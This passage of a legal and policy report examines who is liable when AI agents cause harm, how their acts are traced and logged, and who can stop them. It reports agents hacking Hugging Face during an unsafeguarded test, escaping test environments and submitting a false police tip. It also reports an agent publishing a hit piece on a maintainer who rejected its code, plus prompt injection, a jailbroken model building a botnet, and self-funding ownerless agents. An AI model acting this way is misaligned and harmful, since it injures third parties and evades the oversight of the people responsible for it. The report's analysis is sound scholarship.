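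California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. He accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the community as a whole (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The state calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit singles it out.

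Both suits are at an early stage, and neither is a claim by Hugging Face for its own losses. Even when the company is solvent and admits its models did it, compensation depends on whether the victim sues or can negotiate a settlement.

### When a crime requires intent

LASST's complaint also shows why criminal statutes are hard to apply to AI agents. California's computer-crime law covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission, and AB 316 does not remove that requirement. LASST argues that the AI agents acted knowingly, and that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is very likely true. The claim about the agents' own knowledge is bolder, because a court would have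 to find that software had a guilty state of mind.

A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. Criminal liability is harder to establish when no human intended the break-in. American courts usually convict a company on the basis of a crime that an employee committed for its benefit, so if no employee had the required intent, the company normally lacks it too. Prosecutors would then need an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence, or a regulatory offence that requires no guilty state of mind.

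Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent would close this gap, but it is harder to defend in criminal law than in tort, because a conviction carries blame and can lead to prison, and the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

### The trading company's million-dollar loss

Suppose the trading company's AI agent sends so many requests that another firm's ordering system fails, and the firm loses $1 million in sales. If a human employee had flooded the system on purpose, the firm could sue for trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with someone else's property. The employee would be liable, and so would the company if the act was within the scope of the job. With an AI agent, the firm has to find a human who intended the interference, but the company's staff intended only to buy paper.

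A negligence claim could fail here because American courts often refuse to award strangers damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income during a gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured their people or damaged their property. The firm would have a better case if it could show that the flood damaged its equipment.

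The table assumes that the firm overcomes this problem and that the company can pay.

| Route | Who bears the loss if the company skipped the precaution | Who bears the loss if the company took it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Company | Victim |
| Vicarious liability, ordinary rule | Victim | Victim |
| Ayres and Balkin, if courts judge the AI agent's conduct | Company | Company |
| Product liability | Victim, unless the developer's model was defective | Victim, unless the developer's model was defective |
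| Strict liability for the deployer | Company | Company |

A solvent company has reason to spend $10,000 on the precaution under either negligence or strict liability. Without the precaution, it expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages. Taking the precaution lowers its total expected cost to $10,000 under negligence and $20,000 under strict liability, where it still has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 million.

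That difference affects whether the company should use the AI agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it $15,000 a year compared with a safe alternative. Under negligence, the company gains $5,000 by using the agent, so it does, although the total cost to everyone is $20,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $5,000 and choose the alternative. In practice, the company could not pay most of the judgment under any of these rules.

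### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of liability rule. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Alexander and colleagues describe such a gap as a mismatch between how people attribute responsibility and how they think they ought to.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour.
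2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, so sometimes neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control it.
3. In those cases, no human is responsible.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that people can properly blame.
5. Yet people still feel that someone should answer for the harm.

The usual reply is that a human almost always chose to deploy the machine. This challenges the first premise, because a person can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. A dog owner, for example, can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the dog would bite. OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as a target, but they chose to run a hacking test without the usual safeguards, and the company resumed the test after a security incident.

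The second premise holds better for individual actions than for overall risk. The trading company cannot predict which order will go wrong, but it can know that it will suffer a serious loss in about one year out of twenty.

The reply is less convincing when everyone was careful. If the trading company took every sensible precaution and still caused a loss, it seems unfair to blame it just for using an AI agent. But the company can owe compensation without deserving blame, as careful employers already can when their employees cause harm. A legislature could therefore close the gap in compensation by imposing strict liability, even if nobody deserves punishment.

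Lopez imagines an AI agent that copies itself to a rented server, pays its own bills from a cryptocurrency wallet and leaves no trace of who started it. Lopez says nobody has yet documented such a system. Someone would still have launched the original, but a victim would have to identify that person before suing them.

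## Tracing an act to a person and auditing what happened

Before a victim can sue anyone, an investigator has to find out which software acted, for whom it acted, and on whose instruction. Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. If a flood of requests crashes a supplier's ordering system, the supplier may recognise the shopping program that sent them but not know which of its thousands of customers was using it. Even if the supplier learns that the customer was the trading company, it still has to find out what led to the flood. A manager may have asked for it, the model may have chosen it as a way to compare prices, or the AI agent may have followed commands hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

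The supplier needs to know whom the AI agent acted for in order to name a defendant. Where the instruction came from is relevant to whether someone was careless or acted intentionally, and which software was used matters if the supplier wants to argue that the developer's model was defective.

### The home network

In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, the household cannot answer any of these questions. Claude, the household's AI agent, offers a faster connection and the user taps "Yes". Some of Claude's seventeen copies consult an analysis service built on GPT-7, another company's model, while small open-source Qwen models probe the router and nearby access points. The household's Alexa coordinates with them. At some point, the software enters default passwords on other people's networks, including the defence contractor's.

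| Step | What remains three months later | What the investigator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts the offer | A tap on "Yes" | Who, if anyone, told the software to use other people's networks |
| Qwen models probe nearby access points | Claude's account of what they did, since they have shut down | Which of them found the contractor's network |
| MeshBoost, a mapping service, exchanges data with the Qwen models | Its claim that it only relays what users provide | Whether its own AI systems suggested the route |
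| A program approves the route | The name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which the program gave itself | Which software it was, and for whom it worked |

The program that approved the route seems to have received prompts from both the household's Alexa and MeshBoost, so even a genuine copy of Claude could have been working for either. The program could also have been an impostor. Arbel and colleagues offer one possible explanation, in which a stranger bypassed GPT-7's safety limits and told it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, behind fake optimisation services. GPT-7 then started fifteen Qwen models, which tricked Claude. In that case, the household's own software might have approved the route because of the stranger's instruction.

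The story probably makes tracing look a little too hard. Claude runs on servers controlled by its developer, Anthropic, or a cloud company, so a real Claude would have left a record of the request there, linked to an account that someone pays for. The Qwen models are harder to trace because anyone can download them and run them on a private computer without an account. Arbel and colleagues point out that people who build or use AI agents risk liability for them, so, other things being equal, they will prefer agents that nobody can trace to them.

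### An AI agent behind its user's login

An AI agent that uses its user's login is hard to tell from the user because websites mostly recognise accounts. After the user logs in, the site stores a small file called a session cookie in the browser, which sends it back with each request. The cookie is the same whether the user or the agent clicks. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the requests also come from the usual internet address. A site can look for clicks that are too fast or too regular for a human, but an agent can slow down, and the user may take over halfway through an order.

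Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, concerns software of this kind. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon. On this account, Amazon's servers communicate only with the customer's browser. An investigator would need records from Perplexity or the customer's computer to separate the customer's clicks from the Assistant's.

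Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but stays pending the appeal kept it from taking effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains.

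On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the injunction. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read that word to mean a person. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the key sentence: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The customer was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime statute failed for the same reason. Under these statutes, the access can count as the customer's even if Amazon cannot tell that the Assistant was there.

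The judges limited the ruling to access under the federal statute and left tort claims open, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The result might differ for an AI agent that browses from its provider's own servers, because the court relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers did not access Amazon's.

The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by information from Perplexity's own servers.

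Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's proposed change to the project's code, which is hosted on GitHub. Nobody knew who was running the agent.

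*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes the investigation from Shambaugh's side. Shambaugh asked for forensic help, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed how to extract the agent's GitHub activity. The agent's account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post attacking Shambaugh appeared eight hours in. A human could hardly have kept that up, so the pattern was good evidence that software had written the post, but it did not show who had started the software. The agent's own statements did not settle this either, because it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

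The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent did.

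The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and described supervising the AI agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's configuration file included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator did not know when it was added, and the agent could edit the file itself. Shambaugh guessed that there was a 75% chance the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance a human had pretended to be an AI agent. The operator had an interest in playing down their part, and outsiders had no activity logs beyond GitHub's.

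Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the AI agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account became inactive. The operator also deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), which presumably destroyed any logs stored only there. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. To bring a defamation claim against the operator, Shambaugh would probably need a court to order GitHub or a model provider to hand over account details, which might not lead to a real name.

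### What an audit trail contains

An audit trail is a chronological record of events, complete enough for someone who was not there to reconstruct what happened and who was responsible. The table shows what one might contain for the night the trading company's AI agent floods another firm's ordering system.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Purchasing manager, 4.50 p.m.: "Find 500 boxes of paper for under $20,000" | Who asked for what |
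| Authority | May spend $20,000 and send each supplier 100 requests a minute | Whether the AI agent broke its limits |
| Action | Sub-agent 7 sends one firm 90,000 price requests | Which software acted |
| Tool used | The firm's ordering interface, through the trading company's account | How the requests reached the firm |
| Time | 2.14 to 2.31 a.m. | Whether the requests match the crash |
| Responsible person | The trading company, with its operations manager on call | For whom the software acted |

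The record should also show which AI agent started each sub-agent, because otherwise the trail stops at sub-agent 7, which has shut down. It also needs to include what the agent read before it acted. If a supplier's web page contained a hidden command and nobody kept a copy, an investigator might conclude that the model started the flood on its own.

### Who holds the record

In practice, nobody holds all of this. The company that runs the model has its inputs and outputs, the deployer has the instructions and limits, the website has the requests it received, and the bank has the payments. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell from its own records of the July 2026 intrusion whose model was responsible.

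The most informative log often belongs to the company that the victim wants to sue. That company decides what to record and can later delete or edit entries. A victim usually has to name a defendant before a court will order that defendant to hand over its logs, which doesn't help much if the victim doesn't yet know whom to sue. A court has good reason to believe entries that damage the company that kept them, but a log that clears the company is weak evidence unless someone else's records confirm it.

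American law only partly deters companies from destroying evidence. A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and nobody has complained by then, it has usually done nothing wrong. When a company does wrongly lose electronic records, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the records would have hurt the company's case only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

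Cryptography makes later editing easier to catch. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and a change to even one character produces a completely different code. The trading company could compute the code for each log entry from that entry and the code before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code for entry n, so each code depends on every earlier entry. The company sends the latest code to an outsider every hour. If someone later edits the entry for 2.14 a.m., every code from that entry onwards changes and no longer matches the outsider's copies. But this protects entries only after the company has made them, so it cannot show that the company recorded everything or that the entries were true.

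### Logging duties and what companies document

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider, usually the developer, and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Authorities can demand the provider's logs. The Act prescribes specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

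These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An AI agent that buys paper is unlikely to count as high-risk, so even then the Act would probably not require the trading company to log the flood. In the United States, a draft bill in Delaware would require AI-run companies to keep records.

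Where no such duty applies, buyers and victims depend on what companies choose to record and disclose. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent AI agents. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety test results. For 21, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Public information often did not show whether business customers could monitor each step an agent took. The index mainly covers public documentation, so some of these companies may keep much better logs than it suggests, but a customer choosing an agent or a stranger harmed by one would have no easy way to know.

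### The Philadelphia tip

A company can run its own AI agent, keep the logs and still take months to report what the agent did. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

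Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip had ended up as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so responsibility was clear once it found the tip. But it first had to find the tip among a huge number of records. Anthropic had faced the same problem earlier that summer. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. According to Anthropic, the earliest incidents dated to April, so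 the evidence had been in its records for about three months before this review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, far larger search.

A reporting deadline helps only once a company knows it has something to report. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report a serious incident from when they become aware of it. To shorten the delay in a case like Philadelphia, a company would have to check the logs as they come in, for instance with an alert whenever an AI agent submits a form to a police site.

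### The privacy objection

A log complete enough to settle these questions can also be a detailed record of someone's private life. An AI agent that manages an inbox reads medical results and family arguments, including messages from people who never agreed to use it. The Assistant's screenshots can show whatever is on the user's page. Hackers can steal such records, employers can use them to watch their staff, and courts can order companies to keep them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. That duty lasted until September, and most of the people affected had nothing to do with the case.

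Traceability can also expose people to revenge. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but did not publish them, because a witch hunt seemed unlikely to do any good.

One reply is to log less. A company could record that an AI agent sent an email from a particular account at 2.14 a.m., and store a hash of the text instead of the text. It could keep full records only for riskier acts, such as payments and publishing, and delete them after a fixed period. Another reply is to keep names out of the log. An independent body could hold the name behind each identifier and release it only on a court's order, much as a number plate lets the police find a car's registered keeper without showing the name to other drivers.

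These measures work reasonably well for finding out which software acted and for whom, but less well for finding out who gave the instruction, because that usually depends on the content of messages. A hash can confirm that an email produced in court is the one the manager sent, but it cannot recover a deleted email.

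## Who can order an AI agent stopped, and how

A log can show who was responsible for a flood of requests, but it doesn't stop the flood. For that, someone has to shut the AI agent down, which can mean any of four acts:

- ending the AI agent's authority to act for the company
- revoking its credentials and cutting off its funds
- stopping the computation, so that the program no longer runs
- dissolving the company that runs it

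A company can withdraw an AI agent's authority, a bank can cancel its payment card, a hosting company can switch off its server, and an owner can dissolve the company that uses it, each without the others. Suppose a trading company writes to its suppliers that it no longer buys through software. Its AI agent loses whatever authority it appeared to have, but it is still running and still has a password and a payment card. If the bank cancels the card, the agent can still order paper on 30 days' credit. If the hosting company switches off the server, the agent stops, but the trading company still owes for earlier orders, and anyone who copied the password can still use it. If the owner dissolves the trading company in March after paying for the server until December, the agent can run until December.

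Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a company that revokes a human agent's authority has to notify the agent. Even then, the agent can bind the company for as long as suppliers reasonably believe the authority continues. A purchasing manager who keeps buying after being notified breaches a duty and risks a lawsuit, but for an AI agent the notice is just another instruction, which it may or may not follow. A cautious company would therefore also tell its suppliers and change the password the AI agent uses.

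### Whom a court order binds

Courts enforce their orders with fines and imprisonment for contempt, and neither works on software, so an order to stop an AI agent has to be addressed to a human or a company. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues reproduce in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (2026), an injunction binds the parties, their "officers, agents, servants, employees, and attorneys", and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. An AI agent is not one of the "agents" on this list because it is not a legal person.

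Suppose the firm whose ordering system keeps crashing wins an injunction against the trading company. The company must then stop its AI agent, just as it would have to turn off a noisy machine. If the company refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. Under Rule 70, a court can also appoint someone else to carry out a judgment at the disobedient party's expense.

The firm can get a temporary restraining order before the company has heard of the case, if sworn facts show that the firm would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the company could respond. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial, but the company must get notice first, and the process can be slow. Amazon waited about four months for its injunction against Perplexity. For either order, a private claimant has to put up security to cover the company's losses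 if the order turns out to be wrong.

### What each company can stop

| Who | What it can stop | What can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Its own instructions, and the passwords and cards it supplied | An injunction against it |
| Deployer | The AI agent's access to its accounts, and usually the program itself | An injunction against it |
| Developer | Access to a model on its own servers, but not copies that others have downloaded | An injunction that covers it, or in some cases a regulator |
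| Host | Programs on the machines it rents out | An injunction that covers it |
| Payment firm | Payments from the cards and accounts it runs | A court order freezing the customer's money |

All of them can usually act within minutes of deciding to. Most of the delay comes from finding the right account and persuading someone to act. A victim can often avoid going to court, because terms of service commonly let hosts and developers suspend customers who attack other people's systems. A website can also block an AI agent, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse, but the agent can still visit other sites.

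A developer cannot always stop an agent that uses its model. MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, used models from several providers, so no single provider could have stopped it by closing an account. If anyone can download a model, its developer cannot stop an agent this way, because running the model doesn't require an account with the developer.

Hosts and payment firms are usually not parties to the lawsuit. In *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), a federal court explained that an injunction binds nonparties only if they act in concert with the defendant. It is less clear whether a company does so just by providing its normal service. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to bind a website operator that simply left defamatory posts online, but in 2015 a New York court held that an order against a pirate music site also bound Cloudflare, which helped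 deliver the site's pages. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (2020), publishers who had sued unknown defendants wanted an injunction that expressly covered the defendants' service providers. Judge Lewis Liman observed that if providers with notice already counted as acting in concert, the extra words were unnecessary.

Rule 64 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets claimants use state-law remedies from the start of a case to keep a defendant's assets available to pay a judgment. These remedies include attachment, which seizes the defendant's property, and garnishment, which reaches money that someone else, such as a bank, holds for the defendant. They may not stop an AI agent, because an agent with no money can still send requests.

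Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. Once the Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will also have to suspend such a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

### When the owner dies

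Suppose the trading company's sole owner and sole director dies on Monday. On Wednesday, the AI agent orders $15,000 of paper from a supplier that does not know about the death.

The company is a separate legal person that survives its owner's death, so it ordinarily owes the $15,000. But nobody is in charge of it. A human purchasing manager would soon notice that the owner had stopped answering emails. Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. The AI agent may carry on buying. To stop it, the executor of the owner's estate has to use the owner's shares to appoint a new director, who can change the passwords and shut down the program. This can take weeks, because a court usually has to confirm the executor first. In an emergency, a court can appoint a receiver, an independent person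 who takes charge of the company's property. Meanwhile, the company uses its $100,000 to pay for whatever the AI agent buys.

The result is different if the owner traded without a company, because then the principal has died. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends a human agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it, so a manager who hasn't heard can still bind the estate on Wednesday. Older law protected suppliers less. *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case from 1889, held that an act under a power of attorney was void because the principal had already died, even though the other party did not know. Statutes have since softened this rule. Under the Arizona Legislature's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, if someone acts in good faith under a durable power of attorney (one that survives the principal's incapacity) without actually knowing of the death, the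 act binds the estate.

These protections are hard to apply to an AI agent because they depend partly on what the human agent knew. If the AI agent is only a tool, Wednesday's order is an offer from a dead person. Under the traditional American rule, an offer lapses when the person making it dies, even if the other side doesn't know about the death. The supplier could lose a sale it would have kept had a human manager placed the order, although the estate would probably have to pay the value of any paper it kept. A court or legislature could avoid this result by asking only whether the supplier knew of the death.

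The executor must act. Once the executor knows about the program and leaves it running, the orders it places afterward are much easier to treat as the estate's own.

### When the company dissolves

A dissolved company usually continues to exist for a time. In Delaware, a corporation generally has three years after dissolution to settle its debts and lawsuits, but it can't carry on its old business. Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority ends when the company begins dissolving, unless other law provides otherwise. New orders for paper aren't part of settling the company's affairs, but a supplier who doesn't know about the dissolution may still have a claim based on apparent authority.

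The directors, or whoever is winding up the company, have to stop the program. The company pays for anything the program buys in the meantime out of its remaining assets. If the directors have already paid that money out to the owner, creditors can sometimes recover up to the amount the owner received. In England, property that a company still has when it dissolves passes to the Crown, which can refuse it. A draft bill in Delaware has separate rules for dissolving AI-run companies.

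In practice, most abandoned AI agents will probably stop when a card payment fails and the host suspends the account. An AI agent with a prepaid server or its own source of money could run for much longer.

### *Van Loon* and software nobody controls

The nearest decided case on software without an owner is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), from the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. It concerned Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The pools are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least 20 of these programs permanently impossible to change or delete.

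In 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. Six users sued. The relevant statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them. Nor could anyone control them or keep others from using them, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

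The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, both of which appear in its own definition of property. Willett answered that a contract needs a second party, and here there was only code. He also said the programs were tools for providing a service, not services themselves. The trial court had compared them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with coins. Willett replied that nobody could unplug these programs the way an owner can unplug a vending machine.

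The decision interprets one word in a sanctions statute. It leaves open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the government can sanction, and it doesn't establish that nobody is responsible for harm the software causes. The developers could still be prosecuted. American prosecutors had charged two of them with money laundering, and Dutch authorities had arrested a third. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a Texas judge permanently barred it from enforcing them the following month, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*.

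Willett distinguished the unchangeable programs from others that the developers could still disconnect. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, thinks the ruling may have limited reach because many organisations that run such networks keep some control. Legislatures can require such control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation under which the smart contracts of certain decentralised organisations must "be capable of upgrade or amendment".

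AI agents are easier to stop than the Tornado Cash pools because a language model runs on particular machines, whose owner can unplug them. A pool is a fixed program that the whole network keeps available, and it does nothing until a user makes a deposit or withdrawal. The AI agent's money may be harder to reach. If it is held in an unchangeable smart contract, a court could have the computation stopped, but there would be no bank it could order to freeze the funds.

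### AI agents without an owner

Lopez argues that corporate liability works only when an AI agent belongs to someone. California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion because the AI agents were OpenAI's, but it would not know whom to sue over the AI agent Lopez imagines that pays its own bills. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, raised a similar concern about AI agents that sell faulty goods or run off with a deposit. The problem matters more if lawsuits are the main safeguard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts say American law may not cover rogue AI agents.

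Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to dogs and wolves in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). If a Pomeranian bites someone, the victim can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock expects that thousands of layers of agents could one day report to each other, until no one can connect the last layer to a principal. Weinstock also compares "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task has ended, to stray dogs.

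There is little evidence so far of an AI agent with no owner, as Lopez concedes. Weinstock's example appears to be MJ Rathbun, which had an operator all along, though nobody had claimed responsibility and the agent was still active on GitHub when The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* appeared. Forgotten agents seem much more likely than ownerless ones, but someone launched them, and someone is usually still paying for the server.

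Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, takes the possibility of an AI system with no traceable owner more seriously and lists three ways it could arise. An owner could lose track of an AI system, as with a pet that has no tag. One AI system could create another without recording where it came from. Or an owner could hide the connection to avoid taxes or liability. Fagan argues that making the AI system a legal person would not solve this, because that system could hide behind untraceable systems of its own.

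Fagan would instead use old property rules to find a new owner for the program. A program on a private server would belong to the server's owner, who could turn the machine off. A program in a large cloud service would belong to whoever first gained control of it, just as a wild animal belongs to whoever captures it. Governments or charities could pay a bounty for capturing a harmful program. Hacking laws and cloud contracts would have to change first, because taking control might mean breaking into an account.

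Fagan gives cloud hosts a smaller role partly because they have no special incentive to improve the program or sell its output. That is a reason not to make the host the owner, but it matters less for shutdown, because a host can switch off a rented machine without owning or understanding the program on it. Fagan accepts that control could fall to a host that can easily quarantine or delete the program. Lopez's example uses a server of a kind anyone can rent from DigitalOcean, an American company subject to court orders.

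A victim can often turn to the host to have an AI agent stopped, but the host may be abroad, or the victim may not know which host to contact. An identifier could help by including contact details for someone able to stop the AI agent. An injunction binds a host that isn't being sued through the host's connection to a defendant, and an ownerless AI agent leaves no such defendant. The victim would have to sue the unknown person who launched the AI agent or the host itself, perhaps for carelessly running a program it knew was attacking others.

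Lopez's argument is more persuasive about compensation. If an ownerless AI agent caused the $1 million loss, the host might switch it off the same afternoon, but the victim would still have to find the person who launched it, or prove that the host was at fault, to recover any of the money.

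## Whether people behave worse when they delegate

Most AI agents have an owner, and the harm they cause depends partly on what the owner asks for and how closely the owner watches them. Economists have studied both factors for decades in companies with human employees. Experimenters have also tested whether people ask others to do things they would not do themselves.

### The principal-agent problem

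Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account of the principal-agent problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A principal hires an agent to make some decisions, but the two want different things. A purchasing manager may prefer an easy day to a cheap supplier. The manager also knows things the company does not, such as how many suppliers the manager called. Jensen and Meckling's "agency costs" are what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the remaining loss from decisions the principal would not want.

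In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), Sykes used this theory to ask when the law should make a principal pay for wrongs it did not order. If employees could pay any judgment, and contracts cost nothing to write and enforce, it would hardly matter whether the law made the company or the employee liable, because they could agree to split the damages the same way in either case. But many employees could not pay a large judgment.

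Suppose the trading company hires a human purchasing manager for one year. The manager has $50,000 in savings, and the company could pay any judgment. Extra care by the manager would cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%, preventing $40,000 of expected harm, but would take effort that the manager values at $5,000. If only the manager is liable, the extra care saves the manager an expected $2,000 (4% of $50,000), so a manager who thinks only about money won't take it.

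If the company is liable too, it wants the manager to take care. When it can easily monitor the manager, it can require that care, pay the manager $5,000 extra for it, and withhold the money if the manager disobeys. Sykes found that vicarious liability works best in this situation.

When the company can see only whether a loss occurred, it has a harder problem. It cannot threaten the manager with losing more than $50,000. It can promise a bonus for a year without a loss, but the bonus B has to make the care worthwhile:

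0.04 × ($50,000 + B) ≥ $5,000

B must therefore be at least $75,000. The bonus costs more than the $40,000 it saves, unless the company can cut the manager's basic salary to make up for it. Liability could even reduce care, because it makes employees less profitable to hire, and if their pay falls as a result, they have less to lose. Sykes thought this effect would rarely, if ever, outweigh the benefits of making the company pay. One benefit is that the company then has no reason to expand a business whose profits depend on leaving victims uncompensated.

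The case for making the company pay is even stronger for an AI agent, which has no savings. Sykes noted that when only the employee is liable, a company can gain from using people who cannot pay damages. A company that was not liable for its AI agents would have the same reason to replace its staff with them, even where the staff did the job better.

Bonuses and pay deductions don't work on an AI agent, so the company has to rely on orders, technical limits and supervision. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) treats the principal's ability to monitor as important to whether vicarious liability is efficient. Monitoring an AI agent is easy in one respect, because the company can record every message it sends, which few employees would tolerate. But a person or another program still has to read the messages in time to act on them.

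### How liability can discourage monitoring

A company that looks for wrongdoing also creates evidence against itself. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Jennifer Arlen, 1994) explains how this can make criminal liability counterproductive. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares the possible remedies.

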